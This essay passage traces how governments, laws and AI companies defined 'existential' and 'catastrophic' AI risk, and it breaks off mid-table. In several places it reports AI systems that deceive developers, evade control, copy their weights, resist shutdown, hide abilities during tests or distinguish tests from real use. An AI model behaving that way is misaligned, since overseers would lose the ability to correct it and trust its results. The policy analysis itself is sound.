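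One witness, Michael Cohen, who worked with the Oxford professor Michael Osborne, gave evidence that fits the committee's answer badly. He asked MPs to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that in fact killed everyone. A stronger defence policy would not help, because the government that pressed the button would be trying to defend its country. Cohen's solution was for all the rival governments to understand what the button did, because then, he said, there would be no race to reach it.

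An earlier passage may explain why the committee thought of national security first. In it, the committee warned against seeing AI as something that "creates sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". It saw AI as a tool that people give instructions to and whose output they use. If AI can only ever be a tool, the main danger is the person using it, and security services are the obvious people to consult. The committee also wanted democratic countries to set up a forum to protect one another from enemies who would use AI.

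### The same heading in May 2024

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report on 28 May 2024. It kept the twelve headings but changed most of the text under the last one. That section no longer mentioned Hogarth, Clifford or new biological and chemical weapons. It now described the government's plans to test whether AI systems could copy themselves, deceive people and create more powerful models.

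The committee's report also repeated two ways people could lose control of AI, both from the discussion paper for the Bletchley summit. People might hand important decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back, or the systems might actively seek more influence at people's expense. The committee added a finding that AI agents might seek power and resist being switched off, as Altman had argued in 2015. Its report mentioned terrorism only in a quotation from an international scientific report, which named it as one of several possible "worst outcomes".

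The committee never defined "existential risk", but its use of the phrase shifted from a mixture of dangers to mostly loss of control. It gave no reason for the change. The Bletchley summit took place between the two reports, and its organisers had put misuse and loss of control in separate categories, so the MPs may have adopted the government's newer vocabulary.

The committee's answer changed much less. It recommended that existential risk should "primarily be the responsibility of the UK's national security apparatus", with support from the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. It wanted regulators to concentrate on present harms. Intelligence officers know a good deal about terrorists who want a weapon, but the institute was better equipped to study the technical problem of a model that deceives its developers. The committee was worried by reports that companies had not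 given the institute access to unreleased models. If those reports were accurate, the institute could look for signs of dangerous autonomy only after a model's public release.

The committee endorsed a phrase from the government's March 2023 policy paper, which had called existential risks from AI "high impact but low probability". It gave no figure for the impact or the probability. It said that if the risk became more acute, governments should discuss it at international meetings such as the safety summits.

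### The Lords committee's numbers

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) came out on 2 February, between the two Commons reports. It examined large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and what they might do over the next three years. The committee complained that writers on AI risk used terms inconsistently, so it borrowed a scale from the National Risk Register, the British government's public list of possible emergencies.

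| Level | Deaths | Economic cost | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds | 1–17 |
| Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions | 18–80 |
| Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions | 81–400 |
| Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions | 400–2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions | Over 2,000 |

The committee expected the most immediate security risks (cyberattacks, terrorism, images of child abuse and disinformation) to be minor to moderate. According to the report, terrorists killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021. A single AI-assisted attack would have to kill more than ten times as many to count as catastrophic.

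The committee described catastrophic risk as involving more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or £10 billion in damage, and gave three plausible causes. Someone might use a model to create and release a biological or chemical agent. More advanced models might become destructive cyberweapons, perhaps able to improve themselves. A model connected to the power grid, the water supply or a military planning system might also suddenly fail, so the category covers accidents as well as misuse.

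The Lords report's threshold for a "catastrophic" disaster is very low by scholarly standards. A disaster that killed 1,001 people in Britain would meet it, although that is fewer than one in 60,000 of the population. Bostrom and Cirkovic did not count even an event that killed 10,000 people as a global catastrophe. The Lords threshold is sensible for officials who plan for national emergencies, since they have to prepare hospitals and police forces for events of this size.

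The table does not include existential risk. The report's summary defines it as "posing a global threat to human life", and a later chapter describes how it might come about. Organisations could build extremely intelligent AI into important systems to gain a political, economic or military advantage, and people could then lose control of it. They might gradually hand over control to systems they do not understand, or the AI might pursue goals that conflict with human welfare.

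The committee cited estimates of 2 to 5 billion deaths from a nuclear war between superpowers and more than 7 billion from a biological disaster that caused extinction. The nuclear war would leave billions of survivors, so it would be existential by Bostrom's definition only if humanity never recovered.

The committee separated its tiers more clearly than the MPs had, but it sorted dangers by cause as well as severity. It put biological attacks in the catastrophic tier and loss of control in the existential one. An AI-designed virus that killed everyone would belong in the existential tier because of the death toll, yet the committee's existential scenario does not include such a virus. The catastrophic tier also has no upper limit, so it covers both a power failure that kills 1,100 people and a pandemic that kills 50 million.

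### Three years and ten years

The committee thought catastrophic events were unlikely within three years but could not rule them out. It was "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise in that time and thought it "highly likely" that they would not within ten years. It called the remaining possibility a "remote chance" and wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated".

These phrases are hard to reconcile. British intelligence analysts use a standard scale on which a "remote chance" is at most 5% and "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%. If the committee was following that scale, its judgement implied a 10% to 20% chance that existential risks would materialise within ten years. Few people would call concern about a risk that large exaggerated. The members may have been using the words more loosely, but the report gives no percentages to show what they meant.

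In a later debate, recorded in the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, one peer called the three-year judgement "not very reassuring" for anyone who hoped to live more than three years, but did not mention the ten-year judgement.

The committee's witnesses had disagreed. Phil Blunsom of the AI company Cohere did not see a strong existential risk from large language models. Stuart Russell thought such models were only "a piece of the puzzle". In his view, they could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, an ability a machine would seem to need to overcome human resistance. He was not certain that researchers would need more than 20 years to develop what was missing.

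As of December 2026, the committee's three-year period has about two months left. No existential catastrophe has occurred, and no AI-caused disaster has killed a thousand people in Britain, so both of its short-term forecasts look right.

The ten-year forecast, which runs until early 2034, looks less secure than it did, because the committee based its confidence partly on what AI systems could not do in 2023. AI agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the weakness in planning that Russell described has become much smaller in under three years. This does not show that people are about to lose control of AI.

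The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, confirmed to the committee that there were no agreed warning signs for catastrophic risk. The members called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to describe the engineering steps that could lead to a catastrophe.

### The report for the US State Department

In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, a US State Department bureau invited bids for a study of AI. The bureau monitored dangers such as biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and wanted help deciding whether to add AI to the list. The $250,000 contract went to Gladstone AI, a four-person company, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*.

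In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) reported on conversations with more than 200 people in governments, AI companies and research organisations. They delivered the study on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March. They state on the first page that their views "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State" or the US government.

The study concentrates on two categories of risk:

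- **Weaponization**, in which people use AI to design or carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or to direct swarms of robots.
- **Loss of control**, in which an AI system becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact".

The Gladstone report attributed loss of control to a failure of alignment. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* quotes its explanation that a misaligned system would be dangerous "simply because it is a highly competent optimizer". This is essentially Altman's argument, and is narrower than the Lords committee's account, in which people may also give up control voluntarily. *On the Gladstone Report*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised the report for omitting that possibility, arguing that competition could lead people to hand power to AI even if alignment never failed.

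The Gladstone report, by Harris and colleagues, called both categories "catastrophic", which a footnote defines as covering events "up to and including events that would lead to human extinction". The footnote sets no minimum, whereas the Lords committee had set a minimum and no maximum. An attack that killed 2,000 people would be catastrophic under both definitions. Human extinction would be catastrophic under Gladstone's definition but existential under the Lords committee's.

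Because the study sets no minimum, one of its statistics is hard to interpret. The researchers asked experts at leading AI companies to estimate the chance that an AI incident in 2024 would have "global and irreversible effects". Egan reports in the CNN story *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that the answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone warned that the estimates were informal and probably biased.

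The LessWrong post objected that "Catastrophic is very different from existential". It described the numbers as absurdly high for an existential catastrophe in a single year, but plausible if a catastrophe meant 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, a threshold it attributed to Anthropic. But "global and irreversible" suggests something graver than 1,000 deaths, so the experts themselves may have had different events in mind. The year passed without such an incident, which was the likelier outcome even at an estimate of 20%.

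### "An extinction-level threat"

Reporters focused on another phrase, that AI could "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species". The phrase does not appear in the executive summary, which mentions extinction only in the footnote. The news stories that quoted it left out the rest of the original sentence, so their readers could not tell whether Gladstone meant weaponization, loss of control or both.

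The study's other language suggests that extinction fits loss of control better than weaponization. It describes a system that escapes all efforts to contain it, which implies no natural limit to the damage. Egan also quotes a passage that calls AI of human or greater ability the "primary driver of catastrophic risk from loss of control". The study usually compares weaponized AI with weapons of mass destruction, and one of its examples is a cyberattack that brings down the North American electricity grid. A long power cut on that scale could kill a great many people but would leave most of the world unaffected. Still, the footnote doesn't restrict extinction to either category, and a biological weapon could in principle cause it.

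The press mostly applied the phrase to AI in general. TIME, which broke the story, wrote that "substantial national security risks stemming from artificial intelligence" could, in the worst case, cause such a threat, and explained the two categories only much later in the article. TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) applied the phrase to AI left unregulated, then introduced both categories. It also quoted a computer scientist, David Bader, who saw "a lot of hype" in the report but also real threats.

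Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans* was more definite, stating in its opening sentence that AI could lead to human extinction "through weaponization and loss of control". This links extinction to both categories, though the headline mentions only loss of control. A reader of that sentence would conclude that a government-funded study expected AI-assisted weapons to threaten the whole species, which the study's executive summary allows for but does not assert.

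The headlines also gave the study some of the government's authority. TIME's called it "Government-Commissioned" and CNN's named the State Department. Both stories included the disclaimer, and a department official repeated it to CNN, but anyone who read only the headlines would not have known that the government had declined to endorse the findings.

Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, was more restrained in an interview for GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, saying that AI could have "WMD-scale effects" if people did not manage the risks properly. Weapons of mass destruction range from a chemical shell to a nuclear arsenal, so this phrase also does not specify how severe the effects would be, though the officials who had paid for the study would have been familiar with it.

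### RAND and the United Nations

A 2022 law required the US government to assess global catastrophic risks, and it provided a legal definition for RAND, an American research organisation, to work from. RAND published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* for the Department of Homeland Security in October 2024. The report covers six hazards: asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear war and AI.

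AI differs from the other risks in this list because it can make several of them worse, an effect that RAND's researchers emphasised. For example, AI could help someone create a dangerous pathogen or make a nuclear crisis harder to manage. The researchers also considered whether people might lose power to AI systems, the danger that the Lords committee had called existential. They treated it as one way in which AI could contribute to a global catastrophe, and the assessment's title does not imply that the result would be permanent.

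An AI-designed plague is hard to classify in such a list, since it could go under either pandemics or AI. A government that wants to prevent one needs to consider both, because better vaccines and better safeguards on AI models would each reduce the danger.

A month earlier, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI had published the final version of *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report sorts risks by who or what might suffer, with categories for individuals, politics and society, the economy and the environment. Kamala Harris had taken a similar approach in London when she asked whom a harm was existential for. This approach helps identify people whom a discussion of technical failures might miss, such as workers who lose their jobs or minorities who face discrimination.

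The advisory body's grouping of risks is much less useful for identifying existential risk, because human extinction would end individuals, societies and economies at once and so has no category of its own. The body proposed an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, neither of which depended on a threshold for the worst outcomes. It also suggested that governments might one day need a stronger international institution, with powers to monitor and enforce rules, if the risks became more serious.

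### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at the Bletchley summit asked for a scientific review, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later told Parliament that thirty nations supported it. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, appeared in May 2024, before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, renamed the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

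All three sort risks mainly by cause, so a terrorist attack (malicious use) and an uncontrollable machine (a malfunction) fall under different headings. This avoids the Commons committee's original problem, but it puts a chatbot that gives bad medical advice under the same heading as a system that ends human civilisation, because both are malfunctions.

The interim version summed up the worst possible outcomes less tidily. The passage that the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee quoted lists "large-scale unemployment", AI-assisted terrorism, "or even humanity losing control". The word "even" implies that the last is the most extreme. The scientists added that experts disagreed about how likely these outcomes were and when they might occur.

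In the 2025 edition, Bengio and his colleagues defined loss of control separately, as hypothetical future scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. They said that these scenarios differed in severity and that some experts took seriously outcomes as bad as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Under this definition, extinction is one possible consequence of losing control, whereas the Lords committee had combined the two.

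The separation matters because a loss of control could be fairly small. A program that spread across the internet and nobody could delete would meet the definition even if it did little but waste electricity. A permanent loss of control over systems that ran the world's governments and armies could be existential in Bostrom's sense.

By the 2026 edition, the evidence on both causes had changed. The report judged that existing systems still lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control, but were improving in relevant ones such as working autonomously. It also reported that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes a reassuring test result less informative.

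The reports described how several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Clifford had given 2025 as the date by which models might make such attacks possible. The tests did not prove him right, because they failed to rule out the danger but did not demonstrate it. They did, however, concern the kind of attack that he had described as deadly for "many humans" and had been careful not to call existential.

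## Where did laws and company safety rules draw the line?

United States law defines "existential risk" as covering only human extinction. The definition became law on 23 December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Later AI laws and company rules mostly refer instead to "catastrophic" or "critical" harm, with much lower thresholds. Under two state laws, an incident can count as catastrophic even if nobody dies.

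### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, and Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act on 23 June 2022. They wanted a committee of senior officials to assess dangers that could wreck civilisation and to plan how Americans would get food, water and shelter afterwards. Within two weeks, Mark Green, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed almost the same text in the House as an addition to the annual defence bill. Green's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–54* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2022) uses the same definitions of risk as the Senate bill, word for word.

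Portman's committee replaced the text of the Senate bill on 3 August. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) contains both texts, with the original struck out. The final version is in the U.S. Code's *Title 6*, which collects federal law on domestic security. All three versions define existential risk, global catastrophic risk, and a third term that combines the two.

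| Term | Original bill, June 2022 | Committee's substitute, August 2022 | Law, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | "The risk of human extinction" | "The potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" | Same as the substitute |
| Global catastrophic risk | Events that could significantly harm, set back or destroy civilisation worldwide | Unchanged | Same, without "destroy" |
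| Global catastrophic and existential threats | Threats that could significantly harm or destroy civilisation worldwide, or cause extinction | Unchanged | Threats that could make critical infrastructure fail, or significantly harm civilisation |

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs notes in its report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), that the substitute "clarified defined terms". This changed the wording of the definition of existential risk but hardly its meaning, which had been extinction from the start. The committee left the joint term unchanged.

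Between the committee's version and the final law, Congress removed the references to extinction and "the global scale" from the definition of "global catastrophic and existential threats", and added the failure or destruction of critical infrastructure. American law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would cripple the country's security, economy or public health. A cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for months could therefore qualify, even if no other country suffered and the United States recovered. The same attack would not be an "existential risk", which the law defines separately two paragraphs earlier.

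Congress may have loosened the wording because it also changed who would do the work. The Senate bill gave the job to a committee under the president, while the final law gave it to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, whose staff plan for power and water failures. The list of examples, from pandemics and nuclear war to asteroids and supervolcanoes, stayed the same and did not include ordinary blackouts, so the looser wording probably made little difference to which dangers officials studied.

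The U.S. Code also requires officials to assess "global catastrophic and existential risk" every ten years, including experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. In the first assessment, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at RAND defined the two risks separately instead of using the law's loose joint definition. They used "global catastrophic risk" for serious harm to civilisation at a global scale and "existential risk" for human extinction.

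The legal definition is narrower than Bostrom's and Ord's because it leaves out permanent dictatorship and permanent collapse. Both could still count as global catastrophic risks under the Act, so officials who follow it would put a permanent collapse in the same category as a pandemic from which the world recovers in ten years.

The Act's definitions do not mention AI, but their last example, "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies, is broad enough to cover both a terrorist with an AI-designed virus and a machine that escapes control. The Senate committee's report names AI but describes the danger as technology "being abused", which covers misuse but not misalignment.

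### A presidential order without a death toll

On 30 October 2023, two days before Kamala Harris's speech in London, President Joe Biden signed an order on AI. Biden (2023), in *Executive Order 14110*, defined a class of powerful systems called "dual-use foundation models". To belong to it, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and be very good, or easy to make very good, at tasks that pose "a serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

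- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically, so as to make powerful cyberattacks possible
- evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation"

The first two examples are mainly about misuse, and the third is about loss of control. The definition set no minimum number of deaths, which suited its purpose of identifying models that needed scrutiny before anything had gone wrong. A model still counted if its maker had added safeguards, because users might get around them. The order covered models that were good at something dangerous, whether or not they could end humanity, and the ministers in Seoul took the same approach seven months later.

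President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes. The new order told agencies to develop secret tests of cyber capabilities to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Companies may volunteer to let the government examine such a model for 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

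The Congressional Research Service sees this as a continuing shift from safety, such as making systems follow human values, towards security against attacks. Of the three examples in Biden's order, only cyberattacks still count in deciding which models the government examines. Federal policy still reflected concern about control, however. A presidential memorandum three days later asked national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

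### California's two bills

California's legislators tried to quantify the harm in Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against disasters. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analysed the bill that spring, when it defined a "hazardous capability". By the time the bill reached the governor, its main term was "critical harm", which Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, summarised as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes.

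Those causes were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; and crimes that a model commits with little human supervision. A final category covered other harms of comparable severity. The definition set a monetary threshold for damage from cyberattacks. Harm from weapons counted only if it involved mass casualties, and the definition did not specify how many.

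Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) used the phrase "catastrophic harm" and never "existential". Newsom objected that the bill selected models for regulation by size and cost, although smaller specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions while ignoring whether a system handled sensitive data or critical decisions. He did not say that the bill set the level of harm too high or too low.

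Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". That standard is especially hard to meet for existential risk, because there are no past human extinctions to study.

A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), quotes the legislature's concern about "catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions". The legislature's examples were AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

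According to the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's most capable models will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
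- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight"
- evade the control of its developer or user

An incident would be severe enough to count as "catastrophic" if it seriously injured 51 people but killed nobody, or if it destroyed $1.1 billion worth of property without hurting anyone. Bostrom and Cirkovic had set their threshold somewhere above 10,000 deaths, so the word now covers events hundreds of times smaller than it did in the academic literature.

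Legislators lowered the threshold while working on the bill. An earlier version required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee also reported that changes over the same months cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and simplified what developers had to disclose. Companies may have cared less about a low threshold once crossing it mostly meant more paperwork.

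### New York, Washington and a model bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, it used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares the two states' thresholds as "100+ deaths" and "50+ deaths", which makes both sound higher than they are, because serious injuries also count.

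Legislators had already agreed to bring the Act closer to California's. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the 2025 text and replaced it with a new article. The new version uses "catastrophic risk" and the threshold of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about this risk. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date.

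The two states probably chose the same words for convenience, since a company that sells in both would rather follow one definition. But their agreement also gives lawyers and safety teams at the largest AI companies a practical reason to use "catastrophic" for an incident that injures 51 people.

Some proposals in Congress use no casualty threshold. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act*, companies would report events and abilities that might come before a disaster. These include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), a model's unauthorised attempt to copy its weights out of a testing environment, and abilities that could speed up cyberattacks on important systems. The Congressional Research Service also mentions a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that would set out safety assessments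 and security tests for frontier models.

Both politicians who doubt that AI could cause extinction and campaigners who warn about it use low thresholds. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for years about the danger that AI poses to humanity's survival. Its *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026), a text that legislators can adapt, sets the threshold for "catastrophic harm" at 100 deaths or 500 people with substantial injuries or illness. Significant disruption of critical infrastructure also counts.

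The model bill adds up deaths over any twelve months, while the California and New York laws require a single incident. If a company's models caused 100 separate fatal accidents in a year, the deaths would count as catastrophic harm under the model bill but would not meet either state's definition. Adding up deaths makes sense in a bill about who pays for damage, because a victim's family has the same loss whether or not the other victims died on the same day. But it moves "catastrophic" further from its everyday meaning, since most people think of a catastrophe as one event.

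### The companies' own frameworks

The companies started with higher thresholds. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out safety levels for increasingly dangerous models. It described catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Under the policy, this could happen if terrorists or governments misused a model, or if a model acted on its own against its designers' intentions.

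OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or kill or severely harm many people. The framework used "existential risk" for only part of this class, as Bostrom and Cirkovic had in 2008, but did not explain where that part began.

OpenAI's framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI graded each model in each category, from low to critical. The grades described what a model could do, and none was reserved for abilities that might end humanity. A model could have reached "critical" by being able to help an expert design a new and highly dangerous virus, or to survive and copy itself without human help.

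In April 2025 OpenAI revised the framework and replaced "catastrophic risk" in its definition with "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The new definition is more exact because it says "thousands" instead of "many", but it no longer mentions existential risk. OpenAI also changed the tracked categories to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and dropped persuasion. It made a separate list for further research that included some dangers closer to misalignment, such as a model that hides its abilities during tests or undermines its safeguards.

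Anthropic's October 2024 revision of its safety rules focused on two main AI capabilities: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and doing AI research without human researchers. Automated AI research would not kill anyone directly, but models that improve other models could make every other danger arrive faster, perhaps before people know how to control the results.

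Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 did not put a number on "severe harm". It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, and set "critical capability levels" at which a model might cause such harm without precautions. In February 2025 the company added an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a system deliberately undermines human control while appearing to cooperate. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. Both companies wanted to prevent severe harm but made opposite decisions about the same danger, so they cannot have chosen which causes to include by severity alone.

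The California law now requires large developers to publish frameworks that address catastrophic risk as the legislature defined it. A company that prepared only for thousands of deaths would not meet that requirement, because the legal threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The gap is even larger for financial damage, where the legal threshold is more than $1 billion and the OpenAI and Anthropic definitions set it at hundreds of billions.

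### An attack that kills 5,000 people

Suppose terrorists get expert-level help from a frontier model and release a virus in a large city. The outbreak kills 5,000 people and costs $20 billion before doctors contain it, and life elsewhere goes on much as before. The table compares that outcome with each definition.

| Definition | What it requires | Does the attack meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk (Bostrom) | Extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of potential | No |
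| Existential risk (2022 Act) | Extinction | No |
| Global catastrophic risk (2022 Act) | Serious harm to civilisation worldwide | No |
| Global catastrophic and existential threats (2022 Act) | Failure of critical infrastructure, or significant harm to civilisation | Only if vital systems fail |
| Global catastrophic risk (Bostrom and Cirkovic) | More than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion, with no exact minimum | Almost certainly not |
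| Catastrophic risk (Lords committee) | Over 1,000 deaths, among other measures | Yes |
| Critical harm (SB 1047, vetoed) | Mass casualties from a biological weapon | Yes |
| Catastrophic risk (SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes |
| Catastrophic harm (Future of Life Institute) | 100 deaths, among other measures | Yes |
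| Catastrophic risk (OpenAI, 2023) | Many deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, because of the deaths |
| Severe harm (OpenAI, 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, because of the deaths |
| Catastrophic risk (Anthropic, 2023) | Devastation such as thousands of deaths, which would not have happened without the model | Yes, if the terrorists needed the model |
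| Severe harm (Google DeepMind, 2024) | No number | Probably |

The attack kills a hundred times as many people as SB 53's threshold requires, but only one in every 1.6 million people alive. It meets every AI-specific definition from lawmakers and companies that includes a number, but none of the definitions of existential risk. Biden's order is not in the table because it classified models rather than disasters. A model that helped amateurs make such a virus would have matched the order's first example even if nobody released the virus.

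Whether a law covers a disaster depends on its cause as well as the death toll. Suppose criminals use an AI model to attack a city's hospitals and power stations, checking and directing it at every step, and 5,000 people die. SB 1047 would have covered this, because it included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure for which a model provided precise instructions. SB 53 apparently does not, because the criminals built no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the model did not escape anyone's control, and the law counts a cyberattack only when no person meaningfully oversees it. If the model had carried out the attack after evading its developer's control, SB 53 would apply.

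### Wider or more precise?

Legislators had good reasons to avoid "existential". A regulator can count deaths and estimate damage, but cannot easily tell whether humanity has permanently lost its potential. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident after they discover it, and New York gives them 72 hours. Nobody could decide within 72 hours whether a collapse was permanent, and a reporting rule could not be enforced after extinction.

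"Catastrophic" had no precise meaning before these laws used it. *Extinction of the human species*, a recent paper on the likelihood and possible causes of extinction, notes that scholars have no "single crisp definition" of global catastrophic risk. California's legislators dropped the global scale and wrote an explicit threshold of 50 people into the statute.

The threshold also has a drawback, because the definition treats all dangers above it alike. Suppose a company can afford only one of two precautions. The first would remove a 1% chance of an accident that kills 60 people, saving 0.6 lives on average. The second would remove a one in 100,000 chance that everyone dies, saving 80,000 lives on average in a world of 8 billion, without counting future generations. Both outcomes are above the threshold, so the definition gives the company no reason to prefer the second precaution. It might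 even give the company more reason to choose the first, since a lawyer could argue that a one in 100,000 chance is too small to be "material".

A second tier would solve much of this problem. The 2022 Act has a second tier, at least in its separate definitions, and so does the Lords committee's report. SB 53 could have kept the 50-person threshold for reporting and added stricter duties for models that might threaten humanity as a whole. But that would have required a test for such models, and experts disagree about what it should measure.

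"Catastrophic" in the state laws covers much smaller disasters than "existential" does, but it also leaves out some existential risks. A permanent tyranny that relied on AI surveillance, or a gradual transfer of decisions to machines, might never involve a single incident large enough to meet the laws' threshold.

The AI laws all use a defined term other than "existential" for a disaster that injures 51 people. The exception is the 2022 Act, in which Congress kept "existential" as part of a joint term that covers the failure of a power grid.

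## Did the meaning widen, and why?

Some speakers widened the meaning, but the evidence does not show a steady drift from human extinction towards smaller disasters. In 2023 a few politicians applied "existential" to harms that humanity would survive. Other speakers in the same period narrowed the word to extinction alone, and the state laws with the lowest thresholds do not use it.

### Concept creep

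The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual expansion of ideas about harm. Vertical creep extends a word to milder cases, and horizontal creep extends it to new kinds of case. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) uses bullying as an example of both. In the 1970s the word meant aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. It later also covered single or unintended acts (vertical creep) and the behaviour of adults at work or online (horizontal creep).

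Fearnley and Habli apply the idea to the word "safety". Their baseline is the engineering definition, under which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. They argue that writers on AI have stretched the word horizontally to cover social injustice and existential risk, and vertically to cover users' emotional wellbeing. They offer no evidence that the phrase "existential risk" itself widened, but anyone testing that claim could use their method of choosing a baseline and then checking separately for changes in severity and in kind.

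Whether a term seems to have widened can depend on which earlier usage it is compared with. Albergotti (2024) wrote in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that a small group had used "AI safety" for catastrophic dangers for most of a decade, and that the term had since expanded to cover almost any drawback of software. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the term had always been broad and that the British government had tried to narrow it.

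"Existential risk" raises the same difficulty, since a speaker who lists bioweapons has added a new cause by Musk's standard but not by Bostrom's.

### Ten usages compared

The table below compares ten usages with Bostrom's definition. Nine appear earlier in this history. The tenth is from Phil Blunsom of Cohere, who told a parliamentary committee that existential risk "refers to a risk of extinction for humanity", according to a UK Parliament transcript. He called anything less "more mundane risk". Taken literally, that would class a permanent worldwide dictatorship as a mundane risk, though he was giving a quick answer to a broad question.

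| Usage | How severe? | From what cause? | Whose existence? | Permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 (baseline) | Extinction or a drastic loss of potential | Any | Humanity's | Yes |
| Musk at MIT, 2014 | Not stated | AI that escapes control | "Our", not specified | Not stated |
| Musk to the governors, 2017 | Harm to society as a whole | AI, with mixed examples | Human civilisation's | Not stated |
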